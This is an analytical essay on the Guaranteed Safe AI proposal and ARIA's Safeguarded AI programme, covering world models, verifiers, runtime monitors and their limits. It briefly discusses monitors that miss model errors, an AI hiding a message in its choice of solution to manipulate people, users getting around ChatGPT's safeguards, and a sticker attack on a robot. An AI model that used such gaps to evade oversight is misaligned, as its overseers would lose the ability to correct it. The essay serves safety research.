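*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In this proposal, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The paper argues that tests alone cannot provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

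The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as the video models used to train robot arms, is only one level above having no model. Higher up are models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

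According to a footnote, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. This is the same bound as for the probability of a catastrophe within T steps. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, even a rigorous proof guarantees only about a 37% probability of meeting the specification in reality.

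Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an AI system carrying out a plan needs to predict what happens along only one path, and it can observe the results and correct its mistakes as it goes. A safety proof, however, requires the model to be right about every path that could lead to harm. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

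### The dispute over the world model

In a comment on the proposal, Pathak asked what use a guarantee is if nobody knows what happens when the real world deviates from the model. Pathak would have preferred a guarantee like those in learning theory, which hold for any data distribution as long as it is the same in training and deployment.

One of the paper's lead authors replied that guarantees can be useful without a perfectly accurate model, as they are for airplane controllers. A runtime monitor could also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch the AI system to a safe mode.

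An alarm from such a monitor within the first T steps is an event, so its probability in the world exceeds its probability in the model by at most 1−(1−δ)ᵀ. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the difference is at most 9.5 percentage points. If the engineers accept false alarms in 1% of 100-step runs when the model is right, the monitor will detect the model's error in at most 10.5% of such runs in the world. Monitoring works better when smaller errors repeatedly show up before the harmful one, for example if the robot's wheels slip a little on every icy surface before it slides into the road. In the ledge example, no observation contradicts the model before the fall.

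Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, argues in a longer defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a model has to be sound but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, whatever its exact value. A sound model can therefore allow a set of possible behaviours, as in robust planning, and a proof that covers all of them also covers the real one. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a cell through the proteins on the cell's surface, without simulating a human body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

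As in robust planning, the set has to be large enough to contain the truth but small enough for a guarantee to be provable, and choosing it requires knowledge of the real system. Ammann accepts that this limits the approach to areas that science understands well and where chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do.

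In the first comment below the response, the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds rejects even this narrower claim. Hatfield-Dodds considers it "risible" that sound models could be precise enough to be useful, or that anyone could specify and verify safety properties that matter. He also accuses the approach's advocates of citing closed, well-understood areas to show that it is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. He supports runtime monitoring but adds that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This last claim goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can test that condition, though often too late.

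Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. Someone suggests assuming that people are safe from manipulation if they receive fewer than some number of bits from the AI system. This builds on Ammann's idea of proving that each problem has only one correct solution, so that the system can only give that solution or decline, and cannot hide a message in its choice of solution. But nobody knows what the safe number of bits is.

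In a comment, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, suggests a way to avoid some of these problems by proving less. A board of experts would list the DNA sequences that are safe to make, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make any others. This requires a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it, but not of biology. If the board mistakenly listed a dangerous sequence as safe, the machine could make it and the proof would still be valid.

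### Where the research stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

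In November 2025 the programme cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, but the first-round projects continue. One has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

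Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

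ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for choosing software, not doubts about modelling the physical world. But the objections to world models are also weakest for software, because the rules of a programming language define exactly what each instruction should do. A model of a program can therefore be almost perfect as long as the hardware works. ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", so the guarantee holds only under those assumptions. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely.

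Making proofs easier to produce does not make a world model more accurate. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Work on models of less orderly systems is at an earlier stage. ARIA funds theorists to design mathematical languages for sound models of many areas. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda, not yet a working system, for agents that learn world models they can verify and that detect and correct their own deviations from a specification. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that most current world models are built to predict. The assumptions and limits on uncertainty that a safety argument needs are often recorded outside the model,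 if at all.

### What a fixed δ takes for granted

Even a correctly measured δ describes only the conditions it was measured in. Applying it to deployment assumes, among other things, that the state includes everything that matters. Suppose the ramp freezes on a third of all nights, and the robot slides with probability 0.88 on frozen nights and 0.01 on the others, which averages to 0.30 over the year. A model that leaves out temperature and predicts 0.30 would match the slide rate in a year of records exactly, so its measured error would be zero. But in a week when the ramp freezes every night, the true risk is almost three times the prediction. The model also predicts a 9% chance that two drives on the same night will both end in a slide, when the true chance is 26%.

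Missing variables also weaken the rule of three, because trials that share a hidden cause are not independent. For example, three million trips in one mild winter provide little evidence about the risk from ice, no matter how many robots made them.

The dynamics also have to stay the same. Brakes wear out, and new buildings change where ice forms. If the distance between the model and the world starts at 0.0001 and can grow by 0.00001 a day, it can reach 0.001 after 90 days. The limit on unpredicted harm then rises from about 1 to 9 out of 100. Engineers can give each certificate an expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. The new measurement has to finish before it is out of date, which rules out most of the sample sizes above.

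People and other systems may also adapt to the policy. Suppose that when human drivers collected the data, pedestrians stepped out in front of the vehicle at only 1% of crossings, because drivers did not always stop. The new policy always tries to stop, and once people learn this, they step out at 20% of crossings. If the brakes fail to stop the vehicle in time in 1% of these cases, the risk of not stopping in time rises from one in 10,000 crossings to one in 500.

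Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships from the past are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example for self-driving cars. A car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene seems to have a low failure rate (at most three per million miles, by the rule of three). But the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

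The most useful property of the simulation lemma is that it holds for every policy at once, but this depends on the world's transition rule being the same whichever policy the engineers choose. If people adapt to the policy, each policy has its own transition rule, and a δ measured under the old policy applies only to the old rule. More data from the old policy does not help. Even if the robot has passed the crossing thousands of times, so that the coverage ratio is close to 1, the model can still be wrong about the same square and the same action under the new policy.

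In principle, engineers can restore a single transition rule by adding people's expectations to the state. But they would need data on the behaviour of people who expect the robot to stop, which they can't collect until people expect this. They could instead let the model allow any plausible behaviour, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for people in general. In the crossing example, the proof would then have to cover pedestrians who step out every time, and a robot that is safe even with them might have to crawl past every crossing.

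Trials of the new policy include people's reactions only if the trials last long enough for people to adapt and involve as many robots as the real deployment. Even then, they don't cover someone trying to cause a failure. Three million trips without an accident put an upper bound on the accident rate among ordinary pedestrians, but an attacker who discovers that a certain sticker on a sign makes the robot accelerate can cause an accident on every trip.
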